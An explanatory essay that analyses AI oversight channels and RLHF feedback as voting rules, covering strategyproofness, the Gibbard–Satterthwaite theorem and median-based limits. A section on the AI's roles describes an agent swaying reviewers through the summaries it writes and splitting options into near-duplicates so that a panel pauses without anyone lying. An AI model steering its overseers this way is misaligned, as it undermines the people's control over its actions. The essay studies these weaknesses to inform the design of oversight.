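# Human Oversight of AI as a Voting Rule: Strategyproofness and the Limits of Preventing Manipulation

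## How feedback and override channels combine human signals

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch, judge and correct what AI systems do. During training, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers adjust the model to fit those judgements. During use, people approve an action in advance or halt a system that is going wrong. An *oversight channel* is any route by which human signals change what an AI system does. An *override* is a signal that stops, pauses or reverses the system's action.

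Such channels are becoming a legal requirement. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it with a stop button. This applies to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. AI agents carry out long chains of actions on their own, so human approval of every step is already impractical. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends approval checkpoints at defined moments, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight.

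When several people feed one channel, they will sometimes disagree, and some rule has to combine their signals into a single result. The rule may be a written procedure, a few lines of software, or a statistical fit that nobody involved thinks of as a vote. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces it to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in the eighteenth century, and its modern growth to Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black. The theory matters for oversight because people who understand how a channel combines signals can sometimes get a result they prefer by sending a false one. Whoever runs the channel then acts on signals that misrepresent the senders' views.

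A *reviewer* is a person, or sometimes an AI system, whose signal the channel counts. That signal is the reviewer's *report*, which may differ from what the reviewer wants or believes. A *profile* is the list of all reviewers' preferences or reports. A *voting rule* is a function from profiles to outcomes. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, calls this a "social choice function."

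A voting rule is *strategyproof* if no reviewer can get an outcome they prefer by reporting falsely, whatever the others report. Let f be the rule, p a profile of true preferences, and p′ the same profile with only reviewer i's report changed. Then reviewer i must like f(p) at least as much as f(p′), for every p, every i and every changed report. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses the same condition for AI training, with expected benefit in place of a ranking of outcomes. The condition is demanding because a rule fails it if a reviewer can gain by lying in even one profile.

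A *dictatorial rule* always picks the favourite of one fixed reviewer. It is trivially strategyproof, because the dictator already gets their favourite outcome and nobody else's report counts. A *two-outcome rule* is strategyproof as long as extra support for an outcome never causes it to lose. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a rule that has three or more possible outcomes and accepts every possible ranking is strategyproof only if it is dictatorial.

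### Three channels written as voting rules

| Channel | Reviewers | Permitted reports | Outcomes | Combining function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop panel | Five people watching an agent | "Stop" or "continue" | The agent stops or continues | Stop if at least q of the five report "stop" |
| Three-option panel | Five people handling an incident | A ranking of continue, pause and roll back | One of the three options | 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place; the highest total wins; ties go to the more cautious option |
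| Pooled comparisons | Labelers, as papers on training call them | The better response in each pair they see | A score for every response, which then steers training | The scores under which the recorded choices are most probable |

The stop panel halts the agent when at least q of its five reviewers vote to stop. With q = 1 any reviewer can stop the agent alone, with q = 3 a majority decides, and with q = 5 the agent runs until everyone objects. All of these versions are strategyproof if reviewers care only about whether the agent stops, since an extra stop vote can never keep it running. The AI Act contains a similar threshold rule for remote biometric identification systems. At least two competent people must each verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though European Commission text allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Strategyproofness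 only removes the incentive to misreport, so two honest but careless verifiers can still confirm a wrong match.

A stop panel also limits what its reviewers can report. A reviewer who thinks the agent should wait for an hour sends the same report as one who wants its last fifty changes undone. The three-option panel lets them express the difference. "Roll back" means restoring the state from before the agent acted, and it counts here as the most cautious option, with continue as the least. Rolling back will not always be possible. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) includes both kill switches and rollbacks among the traditional tools that might fail with AI agents, particularly where an agent has taken irreversible actions. Without the rollback option, the panel has two options left, and its members' incentives change too.

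### One false report on a panel of five

The three-option panel assigns points by the *Borda count*, which gives an option one point for each rival below it on a reviewer's list. Suppose three reviewers rank continue first, pause second and roll back third, and the other two swap continue and pause.

| | Continue | Pause | Roll back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the three | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Points from the two | 2 | 4 | 0 |
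| Honest total | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Total after one false report | 7 | 7 | 1 |

If everyone is honest, continue wins by a point. Now suppose one of the two reviewers who favour pause moves continue to last place and reports pause, roll back, continue. Pause already has the maximum score from this reviewer, but the change takes a point from continue and gives it to roll back, which nobody wants and which cannot win. Continue and pause now have 7 points each, and roll back has 1. The tie goes to the more cautious option, so pause wins. The reviewer prefers that result, so the rule is not strategyproof.

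Pause wins even though no reviewer's opinion has changed and three of the five still prefer continuing to pausing. The manipulation works only because roll back is also on the ballot. With only continue and pause, continue would win 3 to 2, and no false report by either of the two who prefer pausing could change the outcome. The manipulation also depends on the tie-break. If ties went to continue, both reviewers would have to lie, giving totals of 6 for continue, 7 for pause and 2 for roll back.

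The other side can also vote strategically. If one of the three expects the manoeuvre and moves pause to last place, continue gets 7 points, pause 6 and roll back 2, so continue wins again. If all five reviewers push their main rival to the bottom, continue gets 6 points, roll back 5 and pause 4. Continue still wins, as it would under honest voting, but roll back finishes only one point behind despite being every reviewer's last choice. A safety team that used those totals to measure alarm would wrongly conclude that the panel was close to wanting a rollback.

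### Reward models and the Borda count

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train language models on human judgements. Developers sample two responses to the same prompt and ask a labeler which is better. From many such choices they fit a *reward model*, which assigns each response a numerical score. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a labeler prefers response a to response b is e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)), where r is the score. Equal scores give each response an even chance, and a wide gap makes the labeler almost certain to prefer the higher-scoring one. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

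The formula is based on the assumption that one true score lies behind everybody's answers and that disagreement is noise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens to the fitted scores when the disagreement is real. They call the problem hidden context, meaning anything that affects a labeler's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the labeler is. They proved that the fitted scores then rank the responses exactly by Borda count, which in this setting is the average probability that a labeler prefers a response to the alternatives.

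*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that sorting responses by the model's scores is the same as sorting them by how often they win. At the best fit, the win rate that the model predicts for a response, averaged over its opponents, must equal the win rate in the data, because otherwise a small change in that response's score would improve the fit. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so responses with higher scores also have higher win rates in the data.

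The panel of five illustrates this result if the three options are chatbot responses and five labelers with the same preferences as before each compare every pair. With honest labels, the response standing in for "continue" wins 8 of its 10 comparisons, "pause" wins 7 and "roll back" wins none, which matches the honest Borda totals. The false report becomes one wrong label that ranks "roll back" above "continue". That label is enough to tie the top two responses, and nothing in the dataset distinguishes it from an accidental error.

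Siththaranjan and colleagues also concluded that labelers can have an incentive to misreport. They deduced this from the known weakness of Borda voting and did not observe labelers misreporting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that contributors who understand the rule could influence the result through the comparisons they choose to supply as well as the labels.

Even when labelers are honest, the implicit rule has consequences that its users may not intend. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions and learns from its customers, who are mostly well off. Most of them prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but deprives a minority of information it badly needs. Under Borda, an option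 that a majority ranks first can also lose. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three of five people rank blue first, then red, then green, and the other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red wins with 7 points to blue's 6.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score. Real training pipelines meet none of these conditions exactly. According to *Aggregation*, oversampling long or controversial responses changes the implicit rule, and so does assigning particular labelers to particular pairs. Halpern and colleagues explain that a reward model with limited flexibility can even rank two responses in the opposite order from every labeler. They also point out that many developers first reduce the labels on each pair to a majority verdict. Fitting a reward model to those verdicts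 yields a different rule, Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head majority contests a response wins. On the panel of five, this would have defeated the lie, because continue still beats pause by 3 to 2 and roll back by 4 to 1. Borda is therefore the right description of an idealised fit and a fair first guess about a real one, but a seemingly minor choice in data processing can decide whether a given false report works.

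### The case for choosing the rule deliberately

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that draws on discussions at a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley, argues that if some rule combines the feedback in any case, developers might as well choose it deliberately. The authors ask which people should give feedback, in what format, and how developers should combine it, and note that social choice theory has long studied similar questions. They expect a deliberate approach to treat a wider group of people fairly and to win broader acceptance. They also expect more accurate answers on matters of fact, since a diverse group is less likely to overlook something important.

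Their main proposal adds an explicit voting step to RLHF. In one version, a jury replaces the single labeler. Each juror ranks the candidate responses to a prompt, a stated rule merges the rankings into one, and the merged ranking is used to train the reward model. Another version trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, simulates ratings for a representative sample of the affected population, and combines them. In both versions, the rule is explicit, so people can inspect and replace it.

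Conitzer and colleagues use a small example to show how the choice of rule affects whether raters are honest. Three people rate a response from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3, and the other two think it deserves a 6. If the developers take the average, honest ratings produce a 5, but the first rater can report 0 and lower the result to 4, which is closer to the 3 they prefer. If the developers take the median, the result is 6 whether the first rater reports 3 or 0. The median is strategyproof here as long as each rater only wants the result to be close to their true rating. Raters might also be less tempted to misreport if they knew little about one another, but Conitzer and colleagues doubt that anyone can rely on this, and compare it to computer security through obscurity.

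Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, accept that voting and model training are similar but argue that theorems about voting need adjusting before they apply to training. Halpern and colleagues identify two difficulties. Labelers judge only a tiny sample of possible responses, so the reward model must extrapolate to the rest, and the trained model's behaviour, which is what finally matters, can depart from the reward model's scores. A jury could therefore vote under a strategyproof rule while the training pipeline still rewarded some false reports. The proposal has not settled the matter in practice either. Wojtowicz and colleagues, writing two years later, still describe RLHF as largely sidestepping the question of how to reconcile people's preferences, and consider it unclear what should replace it.

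### Three roles for the AI system

An AI system can be a voter as well as the thing under review. Since August 2026, the coding agent Claude Code has by default sent its proposed actions to an automated classifier for approval on most individual and team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users had been approving 97% of the permission requests they saw. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, people caught a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The figure for people may be low because the testers were working in a practice environment, where they had less to lose than in their own code. The classifier can approve or block actions itself, but after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision returns to the user. AI systems can also vote during training. In constitutional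 AI, which Conitzer and colleagues discuss alongside RLHF, a language model compares pairs of responses using written principles, and its choices train the reward model.

An AI system can instead sway the people who vote, for instance by writing the incident summary that a panel reads. This *outside influence* lets the system change the outcome without having a vote, even if every reviewer reports honestly.

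An AI system can also shape the options people vote on. In RLHF, the candidate responses usually come from a language model, which tends to produce the same answer in many slightly different wordings. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding such near-duplicates can shift the scores of other responses, a weakness that reward models share with the Borda count. The same can happen on the panel of five. Suppose an agent draws up the list of options and splits "pause" into "pause for one hour" and "pause for two hours", and all five reviewers prefer the shorter pause. Each reviewer's four choices earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, in order. Three reviewers rank continue first, then the short pause, the long pause and roll back. The other two rank the short pause first, then the long pause, continue and roll back. Continue now gets 11 points and the one-hour pause gets 12, so the agent pauses, although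 no reviewer has lied or changed their mind.

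## The case that manipulation cannot be ruled out

The panel of five could have defeated the false report by dropping the Borda count and deciding by head-to-head majorities, but reviewers can sometimes manipulate that rule too. Suppose a panel of three picks the option that beats each rival in a two-way vote, and rolls back if no option does. The first reviewer ranks pause first, then roll back, then continue. The second ranks continue, pause, roll back. The third thinks a pause combines the drawbacks of both alternatives, and ranks roll back, continue, pause. Pause then beats roll back, roll back beats continue, and continue beats pause, each by two to one. No option beats both rivals, so the agent rolls back, which is the second reviewer's last choice. If that reviewer had put pause first, pause would have won. Bonanno, in *Misrepresentation of Preferences*, gives this example with letters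 in place of actions, and finds that plurality voting and the Borda count can also be manipulated.

Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson wrote in 1961 that a voting procedure that could not be manipulated seemed unlikely to exist (Vlek 2009, *Allan Gibbard*). The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved them right in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and the economist Mark Satterthwaite published the result independently in 1975. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that each reviewer may hold and report any strict ranking of the options, and that a voting rule f picks exactly one option for every profile without using chance. If at least three options can each win in some profile and f is strategyproof, then f is dictatorial.

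With two reviewers and three options, there are 36 profiles and 3^36 possible rules, or about 150,000 trillion. Bonanno calculates that about 282 billion of them respect unanimity, meaning that an option wins whenever both reviewers rank it first. By the theorem, only two of these are strategyproof, and each lets a different reviewer decide everything.

### A proof for two reviewers and three options

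We call the reviewers Ann and Ben and write CPR for the ranking continue, pause, roll back, abbreviating the other five rankings the same way. The argument, adapted from Bonanno, applies to any strategyproof rule under which each of the three options can win. We consider one profile at a time and rule out every winner that would give Ann or Ben a reason to lie.

The first step is to prove unanimity, meaning that an option wins whenever both reviewers rank it first. Continue wins in at least one profile. In that profile, change Ann's ranking so that continue is on top. If continue now lost, Ann would gain by sending her old report, so continue must still win under a strategyproof rule. Then change Ben's ranking in the same way, and continue still wins for the same reason. Continue therefore wins whenever both reviewers rank it first, and the same argument applies to pause and roll back.

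1. Let Ann's ranking be CPR and Ben's PCR. Roll back cannot win, because Ann could put pause first, and pause, which she prefers, would win by unanimity. So the winner is continue or pause. Suppose it is continue.
2. Keep Ann at CPR and change Ben to PRC. Pause cannot win, or Ben would have gained by reporting PRC in step 1. Roll back cannot win either, because Ann could again put pause first. So continue wins, even though Ben ranks it last.
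3. Since Ben would welcome any other result in step 2, no report of his can change it. Continue therefore wins whenever Ann reports CPR. It also wins whenever her ranking is CRP, because otherwise she would report CPR. Ann can always get continue by ranking it first.
4. Now let Ann's ranking be PCR and Ben's RPC. Roll back cannot win, because Ann can get continue, which she prefers. Continue cannot win, because Ben ranks it last and could put pause first, making pause unanimous. So pause wins. It still wins if Ann's ranking is PRC, because otherwise she would report PCR.
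5. Keep Ann at PRC and change Ben to RCP. Roll back cannot win, or Ben would have gained by reporting RCP in step 4. Continue cannot win, because Ann ranks it last and could make roll back unanimous. So pause wins, even though Ben ranks it last. As in step 3, it follows that pause wins whenever Ann ranks it first.
6. Steps 4 and 5 work just as well with pause and roll back exchanged, so roll back also wins whenever Ann ranks it first. Ann is a dictator.

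The only other possible result in step 1 is that pause wins. In that case, swapping the two people, and swapping continue with pause, turns the same argument into a proof that Ben is the dictator.

Demuynck, in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, proves the result for two reviewers and any number of options, then adds reviewers one at a time. Suppose Cara joins Ann and Ben. If Ann and Ben always send identical reports, they act as one reviewer, and the two-person result makes either Cara or the pair a dictator. If it is Cara, she also dictates the full three-person rule. If it is the pair, fixing Cara's report leaves a strategyproof rule for Ann and Ben, so one of them dictates it. That person must be the same whatever Cara reports, because otherwise she would sometimes lie to hand control to whichever of them had the favourite she preferred.

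### What the premises mean for an oversight channel

The requirement of three outcomes applies to what the channel can do, however many options reviewers have when they vote. Five reviewers might each rate an agent's conduct from 1 to 10, but if the ratings only decide whether the agent stops, the rule has two outcomes and can be strategyproof. The drawback, as with the stop panel, is that reviewers cannot choose between a pause and a rollback.

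The premise of unrestricted preferences means that the designer cannot exclude any ranking in advance. On an incident panel, a reviewer who most wants to continue may still prefer rolling back to pausing, because they think that pausing halfway through a database migration is the most dangerous choice. A restriction on rankings helps only if the reviewers' actual preferences satisfy it. The software could reject rankings that violate the restriction, but Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, object that declaring reports invalid just forces the people who hold those views to misreport them.

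A deterministic rule always returns the same outcome for the same reports. Under a rule that isn't deterministic, chance will sometimes decide what happens to a running system, which may be hard to defend after an accident. Allowing chance also adds fewer strategyproof rules than one might expect, because Gibbard later proved a similar theorem for lotteries.

Accepting a dictator is less extreme than it sounds. An incident commander with the final say is a dictator in this sense, and many organisations work that way. However, the channel then offers no protection if the commander is careless, absent or deceived.

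A designer can also choose a weaker standard than strategyproofness. Conitzer and Walsh describe one under which honesty only has to be each person's best strategy on average, given what that person believes about the others. A reviewer who finds out how colleagues are about to vote may still gain by lying. That matters more on a panel whose members talk to each other than among labelers who never meet.

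### Rules that return several winners

The theorem covers only rules that always name a single winner. Ordinary votes can end in ties, and some channels return several winners on purpose, such as a shortlist of acceptable responses or two permitted actions for an engineer to choose between. Duggan and Schwartz (2000) examine this gap in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*. Adding a tie-break gives a single winner, but people often cannot predict how a tie will be resolved, so a reviewer who could manipulate the result may not know that they can. Their example is the US presidential election of 1824, which the House of Representatives decided in a way that surprised some voters more than others.

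Whether a reviewer gains from a false report depends on how they compare sets of winners. *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2023) considers optimists, who judge a set by its best member, and pessimists, who judge it by its worst. The Duggan–Schwartz theorem applies to any rule for three or more options under which each option is the sole winner in some profile. Under such a rule, if neither an optimist nor a pessimist can ever gain from a false report, there is a *weak dictator*, a reviewer whose favourite is always among the winners.

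Duggan and Schwartz's main version yields a full dictator, a reviewer whose favourite is always the only winner. It requires the rule to be slightly more decisive, choosing a single winner when all the reviewers submit the same ranking, and also when one of them differs only by swapping the top two. Under their strict test, a false report counts as manipulation only if, whatever odds the reviewer attaches to the ways a tie could be resolved, some strengths of preference consistent with the reviewer's ranking would make it worthwhile. The conclusion therefore holds even if reviewers disagree completely about how ties will be resolved.

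A weak dictator may be tolerable. Under a rule that returns every option that somebody ranks first, every reviewer is a weak dictator, and neither optimists nor pessimists can gain by lying. But on the panel of five this rule returns both continue and pause, so it does not resolve the disagreement. Conitzer and Walsh explain that any fixed procedure for reducing the set to one option makes the whole process a single-winner rule, to which the original theorem applies. They also report that several set-valued rules are strategyproof under other assumptions about how people compare sets. Those results help only if the procedure for choosing the final option remains unspecified and reviewers respond to that uncertainty in a particular way, but an agent waiting for an instruction needs the final choice to be made.

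### Scores, free text and other signals

In many channels, people give marks out of ten, write comments or demonstrate a task instead of ranking options. Gibbard's 1973 theorem covers these channels too, and the result about rankings is a corollary of it. The theorem concerns a *game form*, which is any procedure that turns people's actions into an outcome, written formally as a function g(s₁, …, sₙ), where sᵢ is person i's action. An action can be a complete plan for a long exchange, including responses to whatever others do, so the theorem still applies if a procedure adds rounds of discussion.

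An action is *dominant* for someone if, whatever the others do, no other action would give that person a result they like better. A game form is *straightforward* if everyone has a dominant action however they rank the outcomes. Gibbard proved that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator, here meaning a person who can force any of those outcomes regardless of what the others do.

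This more general result can be derived from the one about rankings. The proof gives each reviewer an assistant, who asks for the reviewer's ranking and takes the action that is dominant for that ranking. The reviewers, their assistants and the original procedure together make up a voting rule. This rule is strategyproof because an assistant who is told the true ranking already takes the best action for it, so no reviewer can gain by lying. The rule can produce every outcome that the original procedure could, so with three or more outcomes it has a dictator. A short further check is enough to confirm that this person also controls the original procedure.

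Scoring illustrates the difficulty. Three reviewers give each of three options (continue, pause and roll back) a score from 0 to 10, and the option with the highest total wins. One reviewer, who prefers continue to pause and pause to roll back, must decide what score to give pause.

| Points from the other two | Continue | Pause | Roll back | Best available result | Score for pause that achieves it |
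|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 10 | 15 | 3 | Continue | Below 5 |
| Second case | 2 | 10 | 15 | Pause | Above 5 |

In the first case, pause is the main rival to continue, and a generous score would help pause win. In the second case, continue would lose even with 10 more points, and only a generous score for pause will prevent a rollback. No score for pause is right in both cases, even on a finer scale, so the reviewer has to guess what the others will do.

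With free text, the result means something slightly different because, as Vlek notes, a game form does not specify which action is the honest one, and a ranking of three actions has no exact translation into a written comment. The result then implies that somebody's best comment will sometimes depend on what the others write. For example, a reviewer who wants a pause might describe the same log file in more alarming terms after hearing that two colleagues are unconcerned. If a language model reads the comments and chooses an action using random sampling, the 1973 theorem no longer applies directly, and the theorem for lotteries applies instead.

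### A robot that learns from several people

Gibbard's theorem also assumes that people care only about the outcome, but a person giving a demonstration may also enjoy or suffer its direct results. For example, someone who teaches a kitchen robot to cook by making dinner also eats that dinner. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) worked out how this affects the theorem.

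In their model, several people each demonstrate behaviour to a robot. Each has a private reward function, which assigns a value to every state of the world. The robot infers what the people want from their demonstrations, combines the inferred rewards into one objective (their sum, for example) and then acts on it. A person's total benefit is

U = α × (value of the demonstration itself) + (1 − α) × (value of what the robot does afterwards),

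with both values measured by that person's true rewards. The weight α rises with the number of demonstrations a person gives, and falls the longer the robot acts on its own.

Suppose an honest demonstration is worth 10 to the person giving it and a misleading one is worth 6, while the robot's later behaviour is worth 3 after the honest demonstration and 8 after the misleading one. The person then does better by misleading the robot if α is below 5/9. If a robot watches someone for an hour and then works for years, α is very small, so the value lost by giving a misleading demonstration hardly matters.

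Theorem 2 of the paper shows that, for sufficiently small α, a deterministic method of learning from several people can be straightforward only if it restricts the robot to two possible courses of behaviour or lets one person choose among the possible courses. The theorem gives no threshold for α.

Theorem 3, which builds on Gibbard's *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978), extends the result to methods that involve chance. Any straightforward method must be a lottery over what Gibbard calls "duple" procedures, which have only two possible final outcomes, and "unilateral" procedures, in which only one person's behaviour affects the result. The theorem applies only if each strategy is dominant for a whole region of possible preferences, not just for isolated cases.

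Fickinger and colleagues also attacked a standard learning method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The robot pools everyone's demonstrations, infers a single reward function from them, and follows the policy that is best under that function. The inference depends roughly on how often each feature of the environment appears, on average, in the pooled data. If one person's demonstration pulls that average away from what another person wants, the second person can overshoot in the opposite direction. The rater in the earlier example did the same thing by reporting 0 instead of 3 to lower an average.

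The researchers wrote an optimisation program that searches for a good overshoot, weighing the immediate reward of a demonstration against how far the pooled average ends up from the demonstrator's ideal. They tested it in a simulated 5 by 6 grid with three features, where each demonstration lasted 40 time steps. The manipulator valued the features at 0.9, 1 and 0. It did best by demonstrating honestly when the other demonstrator cared only about the first feature, but when the other cared only about the third, which was worthless to the manipulator, the program found a dishonest demonstration that did better than an honest one.

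This shows that the learning method is not straightforward, but it is weak evidence about people, because both demonstrators were simulated and the program knew exactly what the other one had shown the robot. Human demonstrators would have to guess what the other had shown, and would need some idea of how the robot learns. The honest result in the first case also shows that a demonstrator's incentive to mislead depends on who else shares the robot.

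### Arrow's theorem and a different argument about RLHF

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem often comes up in the same discussions, but it takes people's rankings as given and doesn't address whether they report them truthfully. It concerns rules that combine individual rankings into a complete collective ranking. Arrow required the collective ranking to be transitive, to place x above y whenever everyone does, and to order x and y based only on how individuals order those two. With three or more options, only a dictatorial rule meets all these conditions.

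Gibbard's theorem and Arrow's theorem are closely related mathematically. In Vlek's account, Gibbard starts from a straightforward procedure and builds a collective ranking from it. To compare x with y, he moves both to the top of everyone's ranking and sees which wins. He then shows that the collective ranking satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship, so by Arrow's theorem there must be a dictator.

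In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) uses Arrow's theorem and a theorem by Amartya Sen to argue that RLHF cannot produce a model aligned with everyone. From Arrow's theorem, Mishra concludes that no voting rule can combine labelers' preferences while respecting all the democratic norms in question. Sen's theorem concerns private matters that a person's own preference should settle, such as the colour of their walls. No rule that accepts every profile of preferences can guarantee this right to even two people and also always respect unanimous preferences. Mishra recommends that developers disclose their voting rules and build models for narrower groups of users.

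Both theorems would apply even if every labeler were honest, so they don't support the claim that labelers have reason to lie. Mishra's conclusion that any RLHF model will be misaligned with every user in some respect also goes further than Sen's theorem, which proves only that rights and unanimity conflict in some profile. Publishing the voting rule, as the policy advice recommends, lets outsiders hold a developer to account, but it also helps strategic labelers work out which false reports might succeed.

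### What "inevitable" means

Each of the five reviewers can submit any of six rankings, so the panel has 7,776 possible profiles. Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any non-dictatorial rule that allows all three options to win gives at least one reviewer a reason to misreport in at least one of those profiles. There could be one such profile or thousands. Researchers separately study how common these profiles are and how much welfare a strategyproof form of RLHF would have to sacrifice.

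The theorem also does not imply that every reviewer will have an opportunity to gain by lying. Bonanno describes a vote among three people in which one person's vote counts for 1.5 points and the others' for 1 each. The person with the heavier vote never gains by lying, because the other two win if they agree, and the heavier vote decides if they disagree. Each of the other two sometimes does gain. Suppose the heavier vote goes to roll back and one of the lighter votes to continue. A reviewer who prefers pause, then continue, then roll back gains by voting for continue instead of pause, because continue then wins by 2 points to 1.5.

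The harm from manipulation varies too. In the earlier Borda example, the false report turned a decision to continue into a pause, which might delay a team by an hour. Conitzer and Walsh observe that strategic voting can even be benign. When voters abandon a candidate with little chance, the result may be the same as an honest runoff would have given. But they also note that an option most people like can lose because everyone expects it to, and since nobody votes for it, nobody learns how popular it was. On an incident panel, five people who each privately want a rollback might all vote for a pause because each believes the others would never agree to more. The record would then show unanimous support for pausing. Conitzer and Walsh add that well-informed voters gain influence over less informed ones, and that everyone spends effort on tactics.

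Every reasonable voting rule can be manipulated, so manipulability is a poor reason to reject any particular one. *Susceptibility to manipulation* makes this point in defence of the Borda count, and concludes that comparisons between voting methods have to rest on how manipulable each one is.

Whether anyone acts on an incentive to manipulate depends on people and circumstances. Vlek lists ignorance and integrity among the reasons someone might not. A labeler who sees one pair of responses at a time and never sees anyone else's labels will rarely know which false answer would help. Five colleagues on the same incident call can hear which way the others are leaning, so they have most of the information they need to work that out.

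## The case for restricting the questions reviewers decide

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies only if at least three options can win and reviewers may hold any ranking of them. If either condition fails, a channel can be strategyproof without a dictator. One response is therefore to ask reviewers only questions on which honest reporting is safe. A panel might vote on whether to stop an agent, pick a time limit from a scale, or decide on each of the agent's permissions separately, but it would not rank an arbitrary mixture of options.

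Except for limiting the outcomes to two, these proposals work by narrowing the *preference domain*, the set of preferences the designer assumes reviewers can have. Reviewers' actual preferences must fit this assumption, regardless of which preferences the ballot lets them express.

### Stop or continue

As with the stop panel, a voter cannot gain from a false report in a two-outcome vote if extra votes for an outcome never hurt it. *Manipulation of social choice correspondences under incomplete information* (2025) proves this for majority rules and for supermajority rules that declare a tie when neither outcome has enough votes.

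An agent cannot both stop and continue, so an oversight channel has to avoid ties. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) defines a quota rule that returns every option with at least q votes, or both options if neither has that many. With five reviewers, a 3–2 split produces a tie at q = 2, because both sides have enough votes, and at q = 4, because neither does. A stop panel avoids ties by setting a threshold for stopping and treating continue as the default. If two of the five votes are enough to stop the agent, four are needed to keep it running, and the two thresholds add up to six wherever the stopping threshold is set.

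A strategyproof vote can give some reviewers more power than others. *Sequential unanimity voting rules for binary social choice* (2024) restates the economist Hervé Moulin's theorem that a rule that treats the two outcomes alike is strategyproof exactly when it works through winning coalitions. A winning coalition is a group whose members get their way whenever they all agree. For example, a safety lead might have two votes and three engineers one vote each, with three votes needed to decide. The lead needs one ally to win, the engineers can outvote the lead only if all three agree, and none of the four can gain by lying.

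These guarantees hold only if the vote settles the matter. A vote on whether to approve an irreversible action, such as deleting a database, meets this condition well because a yes vote leaves nothing further to decide. A vote to suspend a running agent meets it less well because someone still has to decide what happens to the agent next.

### How long an agent may run unattended

Suppose five reviewers want an agent to run unattended for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 24 hours respectively. If the channel takes the mean, honest reports give 7.8 hours, and the reviewer who wants 8 can get it by reporting 9. Without a cap on reports, the reviewer who wants 24 could get it by reporting 105.

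The median of the honest reports is 4 hours. It stays at 4 if the reviewer who wants 8 reports 9, or any other number above 4. A report below 4 would move the median further from 8, so a report of 3 would lower it to 3. No reviewer on the panel can gain from a false report, because it either leaves the median where it is or pushes it further from that reviewer's favourite.

This reasoning requires *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that the options have an order, each reviewer has one favourite, and each reviewer prefers the nearer of any two options on the same side of that favourite. Reviewers can rank options on opposite sides either way, so someone whose favourite is 4 hours may prefer either 2 hours or 24 as a second choice between the two. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Duncan Black with showing in 1948 that the median is strategyproof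 in this setting and beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. On this panel, three reviewers prefer 4 hours to 8, and three prefer 4 hours to 2.

In 1980 Moulin showed that the strategyproof rules for such preferences are all generalized medians. One kind of generalized median adds fixed ballots, often called phantom voters, to the real ones. With five reviewers and four fixed ballots, the outcome is the median, which is the fifth of the nine ballots in order of size. A designer can make the rule more or less cautious by choosing the fixed ballots, as the table shows for limits between 1 and 24 hours.

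| Fixed ballots | All nine ballots in order | Result | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 24, 24 | 1, 1, 1, 2, **4**, 8, 24, 24, 24 | 4 hours | The ordinary median |
| 1, 1, 1, 24 | 1, 1, 1, 1, **2**, 4, 8, 24, 24 | 2 hours | The longest limit that four of the five would reach or exceed |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, **1**, 2, 4, 8, 24 | 1 hour | The most cautious reviewer decides |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2, 2, **2**, 2, 4, 8, 24 | 2 hours | Two hours, unless all five want longer or all five want shorter |

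The channel can reach the same results through yes-or-no votes. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) connects the description based on phantom voters with the one based on winning coalitions. To find the ordinary median, the panel votes on whether the agent may run for at least 2 hours, at least 4, at least 8 and at least 24. Four reviewers say yes to 2 hours, three to 4 hours and two to 8 hours, so the majority limit is 4 hours. The number of yes votes required can differ between questions, but a longer run must never be easier to approve than a shorter one. If 8 hours required two votes and 4 hours required four, this panel would approve at least 8 hours but reject at least 4.

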